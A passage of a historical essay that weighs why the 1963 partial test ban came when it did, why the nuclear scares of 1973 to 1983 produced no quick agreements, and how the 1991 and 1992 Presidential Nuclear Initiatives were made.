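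The best answer to this objection is that the leaders spent those months trying for a comprehensive ban. The crisis revived their correspondence about testing, and when they could not agree on inspections, a partial ban was the only treaty left. The Arms Control Association likewise finds that there was little progress until Khrushchev accepted the Western proposal of April 1963 for high-level talks in Moscow. On this account, the crisis led both governments to seek an agreement but did not determine which kind. This is plausible, but when efforts to reach a comprehensive ban failed in 1960 and 1962, Khrushchev did not accept the Western partial treaty.

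The change in the Soviet position that needs explaining is fairly small. Khrushchev had already proposed a ban in the same three environments in November 1961, together with a moratorium on underground tests, and in July 1963 he dropped the moratorium. This was still a real concession, because by 1962 the United States had carried out 89 underground tests and the Soviet Union only two. Many people in the Soviet weapons industry argued that a partial ban would favour the Americans.

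### China and the talks of July 1963

Harriman thought Khrushchev had made the concession because of his rivalry with China. In a telegram of 18 July, which the State Department quotes, he wrote that Khrushchev's "first preoccupation is his battle with ChiComs", meaning the Chinese Communists. The two governments were competing for leadership of the world's Communist parties. Harriman expected Khrushchev to persuade as many countries as possible to join the treaty, so that China would be alone in refusing, on an issue that poorer countries felt strongly about.

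Harriman called this a theory he was beginning to piece together. He had also come to Moscow looking for signs of Soviet hostility to China, because Kennedy had told him to explore joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme. American officials had considered military action against it.

Some Soviet remarks support him. Burr and Montford cite a report by the American ambassador, Foy Kohler, that Gromyko's wife presented the treaty at a Polish embassy reception as a way to "call [Beijing] to account" when China tested its first bomb. In October, Gromyko agreed with Kennedy that the treaty would make China's political situation more difficult. The CIA, briefing the Joint Chiefs on 30 July, also listed opposition to China among the Soviet motives, along with preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and easing tension in Europe so that Moscow could cut defence spending.

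The talks that the Soviet and Chinese parties held in Moscow that month offer a test of Harriman's theory. On 20 June the British ambassador in Washington, David Ormsby-Gore, had suggested that the chances of a test ban depended on how these talks turned out. Deng Xiaoping, representing Mao Zedong, attacked Soviet positions on a range of issues. The Soviet party's open letter to its members about the quarrel is dated 14 July, the day before Khrushchev received Harriman and Hailsham.

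Khrushchev mentioned a partial ban to Spaak in mid-June and offered one publicly on 2 July, three days before Deng's talks began. This timing suggests that he was not waiting to see whether he could repair relations with Beijing. The failure of the talks cannot have caused the offer, although Khrushchev may already have expected them to fail.

The failure of the talks with China might have helped the negotiators finish the treaty. The Chinese delegation left on 20 July, and on 23 July Gromyko stopped making the test ban depend on a non-aggression pact. The Soviet government had just broken with its largest ally, so it had more reason to want a success with the West. However, Harriman had concluded on 15 July that Khrushchev would sign without the pact, so the breakdown may only have confirmed a decision Khrushchev had already made.

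Khrushchev's comments to Harriman fit the theory less well. He ignored American hints that he should worry about a Chinese bomb and argued that China would be "more restrained" once it had one. Gromyko also refused to mention nuclear explosions in the withdrawal clause. Burr and Montford suggest he may have wanted to avoid giving the impression that Washington was pressing Moscow to act against China. The Soviet leaders could have wanted to embarrass Beijing without appearing to work with the Americans against it.

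The quarrel with China explains the dropped moratorium better than fear of nuclear war does. China would probably hold its first test in the atmosphere, since underground testing cost more, and a partial ban would be enough to make that test look irresponsible. Khrushchev also had little of the alliance left to protect by refusing a treaty that Beijing opposed.

The motive predated the crisis. In March 1958 Philip Farley, a State Department official, wrote that the Soviets probably saw a test ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb without giving up much themselves, and that it could help them resist Chinese requests for nuclear weapons. By 1963 relations between the Soviet Union and China were much worse, partly because of the missile crisis, after which Chinese leaders accused Khrushchev of capitulating over Cuba. The crisis may therefore have contributed to the treaty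 by deepening the Sino-Soviet split as well as by frightening Kennedy and Khrushchev.

Historians have also debated whether the Americans used the treaty against China. According to Wang (2020), Gordon Chang argued that the Kennedy administration had tried from the start to divide Moscow from Beijing, and that this policy culminated in the test ban. Later historians have revised his argument. Even if Chang is right, his argument explains why Kennedy wanted a treaty better than it explains why Khrushchev accepted one in 1963.

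### The German question

The Soviet government also feared a West German bomb. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer had renounced developing nuclear weapons in West Germany in 1954 as a condition of joining NATO, according to *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024). In the early 1960s the United States proposed a Multilateral Force, a NATO nuclear fleet with multinational crews, which would have given the West Germans a limited say over nuclear weapons. Kennedy's officials saw the fleet as a way to contain German ambitions, but CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes it as "anathema" to the Soviet Union.

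In *A Constructed Peace*, a history of the European settlement up to 1963, Trachtenberg speculates that Khrushchev started the Berlin crises of 1958 to 1961 because he feared a nuclear-armed West Germany. If so, that fear gave Khrushchev a reason to restrict nuclear weapons well before the Cuban missile crisis.

American documents show that both governments saw a connection. In August 1962 Rusk told the Soviet ambassador that their governments disagreed about which countries would be most dangerous with nuclear weapons, but that both would be better off if none of those countries got any. Kennedy also left Harriman free to use the Multilateral Force as a bargaining chip in Moscow, although Harriman's written instructions did not mention it.

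The West German reaction is less informative than one might expect. Adenauer complained bitterly to McNamara that Washington had not consulted him, but he avoided the question of a German bomb and objected that the treaty might imply recognition of East Germany. Time's *Cold War*, a news report on the negotiations, describes the same fear in Bonn.

A partial test ban was also a weak way to restrain West Germany. It did not prohibit the Multilateral Force, and it allowed underground tests by any country that could afford them. Between 1964 and 1966, according to CNA, the Americans and Soviets worked out a separate agreement on NATO nuclear sharing. Fear of West Germany helps explain why Moscow wanted limits on nuclear weapons in general, but not why it dropped its demand for a moratorium on underground tests in the summer of 1963.

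### Fallout, finished tests and persistence

Public anger over fallout best explains which tests the treaty banned. American support for a test ban rose from 20 percent in 1954 to 63 percent in 1957, and Khrushchev told Harriman that a ban in three environments met the demands of world opinion. But he had faced similar public pressure when he rejected Eisenhower's offer of a partial ban in 1959 and when he resumed atmospheric testing in 1961.

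The end of the large test series fits the treaty's timing better than the missile crisis does. Burr and Montford estimate that the two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Khrushchev rejected partial bans in September 1961 and August 1962, while Soviet test series were under way. By the end of 1962 both governments had the results of their atmospheric tests, so they had less to lose by giving up further ones. But the Soviet series ended only two months after the missile crisis, so timing alone cannot show which event mattered more. Neither explains the several months of Soviet refusals that followed.

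Other historians emphasise the people who kept the negotiations alive. Wenger and Gerber (1999), in *John F. Kennedy and the Limited Test Ban Treaty*, follow Kennedy's efforts from his first days in office to the July 1963 talks and credit his vigour and persistence. Kendrick Oliver's 1998 book on Kennedy and Macmillan is one of Burr and Montford's main sources for the British role and for the leaders' secret correspondence in spring 1963. When General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, questioned an atmospheric ban on 9 July, six days before the Moscow talks, Kennedy answered that it was "to the advantage of the U.S."

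Private intermediaries also helped. *The role of Norman Cousins and Track II diplomacy* (Pietrobon, 2016) connects the breakthrough to Cousins, a magazine editor who met Khrushchev several times from 1962 on. In spring 1963, Cousins assured Khrushchev that Kennedy still wanted a test ban despite rejecting three inspections. Some of Cousins's language appeared in Kennedy's American University speech.

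Kennedy and Macmillan's persistence explains why they were ready when Khrushchev gave way, but not why he gave way when he did, since they had been just as persistent in 1961 and 1962. Kennedy also had some support in the Senate. On 27 May 1963, 34 senators, about half the number needed to approve a treaty, introduced a resolution calling for another offer of a partial test ban without inspectors.

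### Without the missile crisis

Kennedy had expected the negotiators to resume on 12 November 1962. If Khrushchev had never sent missiles to Cuba, they would still have had the Western draft and similar public pressure over fallout, and the Soviet test series would soon have ended. The Sino-Soviet quarrel would also have continued, though perhaps less bitterly. Burr and Montford note that the crisis at first prevented new initiatives on testing, so the negotiators might even have saved some time without it.

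Without the missile crisis, the dispute over underground tests would have remained. Khrushchev had rejected the Western draft seven weeks before the crisis, and without the alarm it caused, he might have waited longer for the Americans to accept a moratorium. A treaty in 1963 would therefore have been possible but less likely, and one in 1964 or 1965 seems quite plausible. Nobody can give a reliable probability because so many of the causes affected each other.

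If the Americans had failed to discover the missiles before they were ready, Khrushchev could have announced them once they were operational and bargained from a stronger position. American officials already suspected in April 1962 that the Soviets were "marking time" in the test-ban talks. Operational missiles in Cuba would probably have made Kennedy less willing to sign any agreement, and the Senate less willing to approve it.

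The first counterfactual suggests that the crisis brought forward a test ban in which both governments were already interested. Both had proposed partial bans before October 1962, and the final terms were close to the existing drafts. The crisis came closer to creating the interest in the hotline, because Kennedy had seen no need for one in July 1962.

Bringing an agreement forward can decide whether it happens at all. Kennedy was killed in November 1963. According to CNA, his successor, Lyndon Johnson, made reducing the risk of nuclear war his highest foreign policy ambition, so American interest would probably have survived a delay. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, two days before China's first nuclear test. If the talks had taken place fifteen months later, the West would have had to negotiate with a new Soviet leadership, and China would already have had the bomb.

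## Nuclear near-misses that produced no new agreement, 1973–1983

The missile crisis helped bring about two agreements within ten months. The superpowers had several more nuclear scares between 1973 and 1983, but none clearly produced an agreement within two years, the period in which Birkland looks for an event's effects.

### The American alert of October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. The United States supplied arms to Israel, and the Soviet Union supplied the Arab states. Henry Kissinger, both secretary of state and national security adviser, went to Moscow and negotiated a ceasefire for 22 October. According to the Department of Defense's official history, he also told the Israelis they could fight on a little past the deadline. They went much further than he intended and threatened to trap Egypt's 20,000-strong Third Army. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev protested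 over the hotline, according to the National Security Archive.

On the evening of 24 October Brezhnev wrote to President Nixon proposing that Soviet and American troops enforce the ceasefire together. If Washington refused, he wrote, Moscow would have to consider "taking appropriate steps unilaterally". Seven Soviet airborne divisions were already on alert, and the Soviet airlift to the Arab states had suddenly stopped, which could have freed the planes to carry troops.

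Kissinger and six other officials met at the White House at about 10:40 that night and decided to put American forces worldwide on DEFCON 3. The scale runs from DEFCON 5, normal peacetime readiness, to DEFCON 1, when nuclear war is imminent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Showdown as Nixon Slept* describes DEFCON 3 as the highest level of peacetime readiness. The Strategic Air Command prepared many more bombers than usual for quick take-off, missile crews increased their readiness, and commanders cancelled leave. American forces had not been as ready for war with the Soviet Union since the Cuban crisis.

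Admiral Thomas Moorer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ordered the alert at 11:41 p.m. at the direction of the defense secretary, James Schlesinger. Nixon was in bed, distraught over the Watergate scandal, and his chief of staff, Alexander Haig, would not wake him. Nixon approved the alert the next morning, then falsely told reporters that he had ordered it himself. The Nixon Foundation (2014) also credits him with raising the alert. Schlesinger later recalled Haig leaving the meeting and returning with Nixon's decisions. The Pentagon's historians conclude that either Haig was pretending to consult Nixon or Schlesinger remembered wrongly.

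The Soviets noticed the alert at once but did not understand the reason for it. According to the Pentagon history, Brezhnev had added the threat to the letter as a bluff, and his government had no serious plans to intervene. Kissinger thought Moscow was exploiting Watergate, which Soviet leaders barely understood. Some of Brezhnev's colleagues wanted to mobilise, but he ignored the alert, saying of Nixon, "Let him cool down and explain the nuclear alert first." An article summarised in Russia Matters' *Brezhnev and Nixon* also blames bad crisis management rather than Soviet aggression.

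The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, learned of the alert from the radio before Kissinger's deputy called him, according to his *Supplement to the Record of a Conversation with Kissinger's Deputy, Scowcroft* (Dobrynin, 1973). A day later he complained to Haig that the crisis was artificial. His *Record of a Conversation with A. Haig* (Dobrynin, 1973) states that the White House had telephoned him almost every hour that night to ask that Moscow wait for Nixon's reply. Nobody mentioned the alert in those calls, in the reply itself or over the hotline. Dobrynin had an obvious interest in playing down Brezhnev's threat, but Schlesinger's statement that the alert was itself the message supports Dobrynin's complaint about communication.

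In the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War, signed on 22 June 1973, Nixon and Brezhnev had already promised urgent consultations whenever events seemed to risk a nuclear conflict. Four months later, Kissinger's group raised the alert before answering Brezhnev's letter. A new agreement to consult would have repeated a promise that had just failed, and neither government had a stronger measure ready.

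Neither government wanted to dwell on the episode either. Kissinger thought the alert had succeeded, and Schlesinger told reporters that the two countries had been "very far away from a confrontation". Brezhnev wanted to protect his improved relations with Washington. The UN Security Council soon adopted another ceasefire resolution, and Kissinger turned to negotiating a Middle East settlement.

The press reported the alert within hours, so secrecy cannot explain the lack of a new measure. Because reporters suspected that the White House had exaggerated the danger to distract from Watergate, the alert increased distrust of Nixon more than it created demand for arms control.

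### False warnings in the United States and the Soviet Union

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went on the highest alert, bomber crews boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and American leaders decided not to retaliate.

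According to a memo to President Carter held by the National Security Archive, a false warning had entered the computer system by mistake. The system then sent it automatically to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The Archive attributes the mistake to routine testing of an overworked computer.

Worn-out computer chips produced more false warnings in June 1980. Early on 3 June, a warning led commanders to assess the threat in a conference call. Almost identical data appeared on 6 June. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), some bomber crews started their engines, but officers resolved the problem without another conference call.

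In a well-known story about one of these incidents, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, said he was about to telephone the president when he learned that the warning was false. But notes that his assistant William Odom made at the time raise doubts about the early-morning call to Brzezinski, according to *On June 3, 1980, warning*, a forum post on the declassified records. Brzezinski may have confused two false alarms.

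The public learned of the American false alarms within days. Reports of the 1979 alarm worried Soviet leaders enough that they complained to Washington. But the faults were in American equipment, and the Air Force could replace a chip or change its testing without Soviet consent. The two governments also already had a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents, which according to Miller called for hotline messages about military activities the other side might misunderstand.

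Relations then became much worse. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan less than seven weeks after the first false alarm. Carter then asked the Senate to delay its vote on SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that he and Brezhnev had signed in June 1979. He later said that the hotline message he sent about the invasion was his toughest as president.

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The system had been in service for about a year and could give at most 25 minutes' warning. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellites registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust.

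The historian Simon Miles writes in *The War Scare That Wasn’t* (2020) that the General Staff knew of Petrov's decision and accepted it immediately. One of his main sources is a 1993 account by Yurii Votintsev, who had commanded the Soviet missile defence forces. In the popular version, told in The Conversation's *How the world reached the brink of nuclear war*, Petrov prevented a panicked retaliation by not informing his superiors. The alarm remained secret until the 1990s, so it could not have created public pressure in 1983.

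Miles argues that officers who expected an American attack would have questioned Petrov's judgement. This is reasonable, but he also notes that Soviet officials had limited confidence in their own technology, so they could have feared an attack and still distrusted a new satellite system.

### The dispute over Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO headquarters practised the decisions and procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some accounts give other dates, and Unredacted's *War Scare* (2017) corrects an article that had it start on 2 November. The exercise came at the end of a larger series of manoeuvres in which the United States flew 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence. During Able Archer, some crews practised with realistic dummy warheads.

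The public first learned of the exercise in 1988, from a book about Soviet defectors. The book relied on Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had spied for Britain, and reported that the exercise had brought the Kremlin close to panic.

The American government reviewed the episode because of Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots. As a senior air force intelligence officer in Europe in 1983, he saw Soviet forces increase their readiness but decided against a matching American alert. In January 1989 he wrote to senior intelligence officials that they had not taken the scare seriously enough, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"*. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, an independent panel, then studied hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials.

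The board finished its report in February 1990. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the board's findings after a twelve-year effort to get the report released. The board found that the Soviet Union had flown more than 36 intelligence flights and grounded other aircraft from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep them available for combat. Helicopters had also moved nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them.

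The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and it believed that some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer an attack. It also said that a 1984 intelligence estimate had been overconfident in finding no real Soviet fear of imminent conflict. Nate Jones and his colleagues conclude that the war scare was real.

Miles disagrees, relying mainly on archives in countries once allied with the Soviet Union and on interviews with Soviet officials. East German officers knew the exercise scenario in advance and reported that it did not reflect NATO's actual intentions. An East German spy at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war. The Soviets also listened to the communications NATO would use to release nuclear weapons, and expected to recognise a real order.

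Supporters of the war-scare account emphasize RYaN, a Soviet intelligence project for detecting preparations for a nuclear attack. According to the board, its computer model contained 40,000 factors. Miles replies that RYaN was still a research project in 1983, and that the Soviet Union and its allies did not settle the list of 292 warning signs until 1986. A month before the exercise, the head of the KGB's foreign intelligence told the East Germans that the central decisions about RYaN had not yet been made.

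Miles's best evidence comes from the Politburo, the main Soviet decision-making body, which would have had to help decide on any pre-emptive strike. It met four days after Able Archer and discussed only domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, said the exercise never came to its attention. Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, was too ill to attend, but his guards remembered no emergency meetings at his bedside.

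Miles accepts that some Soviet forces increased their readiness, but attributes this partly to the national holiday on 7 November and to routine signalling during NATO exercises. He adds that the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved to simulated nuclear use. According to the board, the aircraft stayed grounded for one day longer, which slightly weakens this argument. Miles defended his view in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983* (2021), after the government released more American records.

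The board had good information about Soviet military movements but had to infer the reasons for them from outside. Miles's sources are closer to Soviet thinking, although the KGB's archives are still mostly closed and retired officers may not want to admit they were afraid. On this evidence, some Soviet commanders probably took precautions against a real attack, but the political leaders probably did not expect one. The available evidence does not establish that they nearly launched a nuclear war.

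### Why no quick agreement followed

The scares differed in who knew about them and how soon.

| Event | Who was aware of a danger at the time | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| American alert, October 1973 | Both governments, which blamed each other | Within hours |
| NORAD false alarms, 1979 and 1980 | American officials, then Soviet leaders through press reports | Within days |
| Soviet satellite alarm, September 1983 | Soviet officers | In the 1990s |
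| Able Archer 83, November 1983 | Perroots and probably some Soviet commanders | 1988 |

Secrecy is a good explanation for the two 1983 cases, because hardly anyone could demand an agreement in response to an event they had never heard of. It explains little about 1973, 1979 or 1980, although a history the Air Force released in 2009 still concealed the 1973 alert, according to the National Security Archive.

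More importantly, the two governments rarely saw the same danger. In October 1973 the Americans feared Soviet intervention, while Dobrynin thought the White House had invented the crisis. After the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, the Soviets had reason to worry about American computers, but the Americans already knew there had been no attack. When Britain warned Washington after Able Archer that the Soviets had been afraid, some American officials suspected an attempt to make President Reagan soften his language, according to Jones and colleagues. During the Cuban crisis, by contrast, both leaders had known about the same missiles and the same risk of war.

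The lack of a prepared text is a weaker explanation. The agreements of 1971 and 1973 already covered warnings and consultation, and in 1983 both governments had proposals for limiting missiles in Europe, though none that the two could agree on.

Poor relations between the United States and the Soviet Union help explain why the near-misses produced no new agreement, at least after 1979. The Reagan administration was expanding its nuclear forces and preparing to deploy new missiles in Western Europe, while Soviet officials suspected it of seeking the ability to strike first. But relations had been much better in 1973, so hostility cannot explain every case.

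Changes in the Soviet leadership also made agreement harder in the early 1980s. Brezhnev died in November 1982, Andropov in February 1984 and Konstantin Chernenko in March 1985. In June 1983 Andropov told Averell Harriman, who had negotiated the test ban twenty years earlier, that war could happen "through miscalculation". But Andropov was last seen in public that August and was making policy from his sickbed by the time of Able Archer.

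The best-known shock of 1983 came on 1 September, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. According to Miles, Russian memoirs treat this, rather than Able Archer, as the most dangerous moment of the period. On 24 November the Politburo decided that Soviet forces would not shoot down another foreign aircraft that strayed into Soviet airspace. The deaths therefore changed Soviet policy in twelve weeks, but Moscow could make this change without another country's agreement.

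### Whether the effects came late

One objection is that the scare of 1983 did lead to agreements, but more slowly than the Cuban crisis had. The strongest evidence is Reagan's change of tone. On 18 November, a week after Able Archer, he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that he should reassure them. On 16 January 1984 he gave a conciliatory speech about the two countries' shared interest in avoiding war. Jones and colleagues report that he called the events "really scary" after reading a CIA memo on Soviet behaviour.

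That memo is dated 19 June 1984, five months after the speech, so it cannot explain the speech. Reagan did not mention Able Archer in the diary entry. In October he had written that a television film about nuclear war, *The Day After*, left him "greatly depressed". He worried about Soviet fear in November 1983, but there is little evidence that the exercise caused his worry. He had other reasons for a softer tone, including the 1984 election.

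The hotline upgrade seems to fit the objection better, but the two governments were already negotiating it before the satellite alarm and Able Archer. Reagan proposed adding facsimile machines, which could send documents and maps, in May 1983, and talks began that August. The governments agreed to add them on 17 July 1984, 249 days after Able Archer ended. The test ban treaty came 281 days after the Cuban crisis. The 1983 scare might have helped to finish the hotline negotiation, but there is no good evidence that it did.

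The evidence that Able Archer led to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers is equally weak. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on 15 September 1987 to set up these offices in Washington and Moscow to exchange notices about missile launches and other military activities. American senators, including Sam Nunn, had been promoting such centres since before Able Archer, and nearly four years of diplomacy separated the exercise from the agreement.

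The connection to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty is even more indirect. The treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Reagan had proposed eliminating the longer-range missiles in this class in November 1981. The Soviet delegation walked out of the talks twelve days after Able Archer because the new American missiles were arriving in Europe, and negotiations did not resume until March 1985.

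E-International Relations credits European peace movements and new Soviet leaders with ending the missile dispute. The change of leaders fits the timing better than Able Archer does, since Gorbachev took office the month talks resumed and later made the concessions that allowed a treaty. The Able Archer scare may have made Reagan more willing to negotiate with him, but it probably did not influence Gorbachev's concessions if he was right that the exercise never reached the Politburo.

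## The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–1992

On 18 August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials detained Gorbachev in Crimea, and the next day they tried to seize power. They wanted to stop the signing, planned for 20 August, of a treaty that would have turned the Soviet Union into a looser confederation. Boris Yeltsin, the newly elected president of the Russian republic, opposed them, and the coup collapsed on 21 August. On 27 September, 37 days later, President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in American nuclear forces and called on the Soviet Union to match them. Gorbachev answered with his own cuts on 5 October. These announcements and a second pair in January 1992, all made without a negotiated text, became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

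### The coup and the warheads

The coup made American officials doubt who controlled the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Bidgood and Revill quote one scholar as saying it caused a "loss of civilian control" over the weapons. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2012), which draws on interviews with participants, reports that the concern continued after Gorbachev's return because the central government was so weak. Officials worried most about tactical nuclear weapons, shorter-range weapons meant for use on or near a battlefield. The Soviet Union had spread them widely, and they were smaller and easier to move than the warheads of long-range, or strategic, missiles. In public, Bush said only that the United States had probably not been at greater risk of attack during the coup, and that both countries could do more to keep Soviet weapons safe.

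The Soviet Union also seemed likely to break up. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were close to independence, and each had Soviet warheads on its territory. Bush knew Gorbachev and Yeltsin but could not tell how long either would remain in power. He and Gorbachev had signed START, the treaty on strategic weapons, three weeks before the coup, after almost ten years of negotiation. Even a one-year negotiation would not have finished before the Soviet Union dissolved in December.

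Most of the ideas Bush took up in September were older than the coup. In May 1990 he had cancelled a new short-range missile and new artillery warheads for Europe. That July NATO called for removing nuclear artillery from Europe, but only by agreement with Moscow. A Pentagon review of the American nuclear war plan, completed in April 1991, found that the United States had far more strategic weapons than it needed to deter the Soviet Union.

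In spring 1991 Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, proposed eliminating nuclear artillery shells, which he considered troublesome, expensive to modernise and unnecessary now that conventional weapons were so accurate. The defense secretary, Dick Cheney, and all four service chiefs opposed him. Many senior naval officers wanted to remove all nuclear weapons from their ships except the long-range missiles on submarines, because carrying the other weapons complicated visits to foreign ports.

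The National Security Archive adds that Bush's initiatives took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier. Gorbachev called the initiatives a continuation of his 1986 summit with Reagan in Reykjavik. So although Bush had no prepared text when the coup came, his officials had already thought through many of the parts. The cut in nuclear artillery took almost fifteen months, counted from NATO's proposal of July 1990.

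### Three weeks in September

Brent Scowcroft, the national security adviser, proposed giving up all tactical nuclear weapons except those carried by aircraft. He thought one announcement could solve several problems. After German unification, short-range weapons in Europe would have exploded on German territory if used. South Korea was suggesting that the Americans remove their nuclear weapons to help its talks with North Korea, but Scowcroft feared that a withdrawal from Korea alone would look like the start of an American retreat. Some countries were also reluctant to admit nuclear-armed ships.

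Bush and Scowcroft discussed the idea over the Labor Day weekend, and on 5 September Bush raised it with the National Security Council. He asked whether the armed forces could do anything to save money and to show that they recognised "a new world out there". According to Robert Gates, then Scowcroft's deputy, Cheney had already expressed doubts about going further.

The next morning Brigadier General Gary Curtin, who had represented the Joint Chiefs in the START talks, met officers from each of the services. At first they wanted to hold some weapons back to trade with Moscow later, as they would have done before a negotiation. Curtin told them that Powell wanted measures the United States could carry out immediately. They put together an ambitious package in a few days, and Powell surprised them by endorsing all of it. Curtin later called the process "bizarre" for anyone used to arms control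 negotiations.

Cheney's civilian staff, who would normally have taken part from the start, saw the package only after Powell had approved it. They believed tactical weapons based abroad helped reassure allies. They agreed to withdraw the ground-launched and naval weapons but wanted to keep a large share of both in storage. Cheney chose a middle course, under which the United States would destroy all the ground-launched warheads and about half of the naval ones. His staff also added the explicit challenge to the Soviet Union. The White House and the Joint Staff had hoped for a Soviet response but had planned only American steps. Bush approved the package without changes.

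Arms control officials at the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had no part in this work. The CIA supplied figures on Soviet forces without knowing what they were for. Kennedy had also kept his circle small in 1963, but Harriman still had to bargain with Gromyko over each article, whereas in 1991 the Americans had to agree only among themselves.

Gorbachev and the main allied leaders received letters on the morning of 27 September, and Bush then telephoned them. When Bush reached Gorbachev at 9:22, Gorbachev had already consulted his defence and foreign ministries, according to the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation* (1991). Gorbachev said he could give only an answer in principle, but that it was positive. The two men then worked out what Bush would say on television that night about Gorbachev's reaction.

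### What the presidents promised

The main promises that each president made about his own forces, without conditions, were as follows.

| Weapon class | Bush, 27 September 1991 | Gorbachev, 5 October 1991 | Yeltsin, 29 January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear artillery and short-range missiles | Destroy all, about 2,100 warheads | Destroy all | Confirmed |
| Nuclear land mines | None left | Destroy all | Confirmed |
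| Air-defence warheads | None left | Store centrally, destroy a portion | Destroy half |
| Naval tactical weapons | Withdraw all, destroy about half | Withdraw all, destroy a portion | Destroy a third |
| Air-launched tactical weapons | Cancel a planned missile | No unconditional step | Destroy half |
| Strategic bombers | Take all off alert | Take all off alert | Stop building two types |
| Land-based strategic missiles | Take all Minuteman II missiles off alert, cancel two mobile programmes | Take 503 missiles off alert, cancel a small mobile missile | Speed up the START cuts |
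| Missile submarines | No change | Retire three more, with 48 launchers | Patrols halved, with further cuts to follow |

Gorbachev also promised to reduce strategic warheads to 5,000 instead of the 6,000 that START allowed, to cut the armed forces by 700,000 people and to stop nuclear testing for a year. In mid-October, NATO also cut its stock of American nuclear bombs in Europe, from about 1,400 to 700 according to press reports.

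Bush's second round, on 28 January 1992, dealt only with strategic weapons. He stopped B-2 bomber production at 20 aircraft, cancelled the remaining programme for a small land-based missile, and ended production of the Peacekeeper missile and of new warheads for submarine missiles.

The presidents made other offers conditional on a response. Bush wanted an agreement to eliminate land-based missiles with several warheads, because one or two attacking warheads could destroy a missile carrying many, which gave each side a reason to fire first in a crisis. Gorbachev offered to scrap all naval tactical weapons and to put the nuclear weapons of front-line aircraft into storage if the United States did the same. But the storage offer would have meant removing American bombs from Europe, and Washington refused it. Yeltsin repeated the storage offer and proposed that both sides end submarine patrols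 and give up anti-satellite weapons, which the Americans also rejected.

Some of the unconditional promises changed little. Soviet bombers were not normally on alert, and START already required the Soviet Union to retire the submarines. According to a CIA paper of October 1991, in The Black Vault's *Gorbachev's Response to the US Nuclear Initiative*, the Soviets had already deactivated some of the 503 missiles. The Senate had voted in September, before Bush's speech, not to fund the mobile missiles he cancelled. American crews could have put the Minuteman II missiles back on alert as easily as they had taken them off.

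The tactical cuts were much larger. Gorbachev's pledges covered 75 percent of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons, according to World History Commons' *CIA briefing on Soviet Tactical Nuclear Forces*.

### Why each side could act first

A government that takes a unilateral-reciprocal step by cutting its own weapons gains A if its rival does nothing and a further B if the rival follows. If the probability that the rival follows is p, acting first is worthwhile when A + pB is greater than zero. The government need not trust its rival if A is positive, but if A is negative, the expected gain from the rival's response, pB, has to exceed the loss.

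For the United States in 1991, A was probably positive. The armed forces no longer wanted many of the weapons, and some allies did not want them on their soil or in their ports. Cheney expected no large savings in the short term but put the lifetime savings from three cancelled programmes at $20.2 billion. If Moscow had done nothing, the United States would have lost little militarily, because it would still have had its submarines, its bombs in Europe and a stock of naval weapons that it could return to ships. But the Americans' greatest worry, the security of Soviet warheads, would have remained, because only the Soviet government could secure them.

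One objection to acting first is that a rival has less reason to make concessions in return for a cut it has already received. This is why negotiators often keep weapons they don't need as bargaining chips, and why Curtin's officers first wanted to hold some back. But this can keep unwanted weapons in service for years. Bush argued in his speech that talks on nuclear artillery would "only perpetuate these systems".

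Gorbachev had his own reasons to follow. The other republics were more likely to let Russia collect the tactical warheads on their territory if Russia planned to destroy them rather than add them to its own arsenal. The cuts also saved money during an economic crisis. A Soviet defence-industry official estimated the savings at about 11 billion roubles. Citing the diary of Gorbachev's adviser Anatoly Chernyaev, Bidgood and Revill report that many senior officials doubted Bush's sincerity and had to be persuaded. Soviet officials also considered giving up all the country's strategic bombers, but the defence minister, a former air force officer, refused.

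Because the two governments acted separately, they also avoided an argument about what counted as an equal cut, which they would have had to settle in a treaty. The United States kept bombers on alert, which the Soviet Union rarely did, but only the Soviet Union had mobile long-range missiles. Bush could therefore take American bombers off alert and ask Gorbachev to keep the Soviet mobile missiles at their bases.

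An American delegation arrived in Moscow on 5 October to press for a favourable answer. Soon after it landed, its leader, Reginald Bartholomew, received the text of the speech Gorbachev would give that evening. The next day the two sides spent nine hours discussing how to carry out their promises, according to the *Record of the Main Content of Consulations* (1991). Bartholomew later told Alexander Yakovlev, a senior Soviet reformer, that the initiatives resulted from "an incredible act of will for both sides" (*Main Content of the Conversation* (1991)).

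### The moratorium Washington did not match

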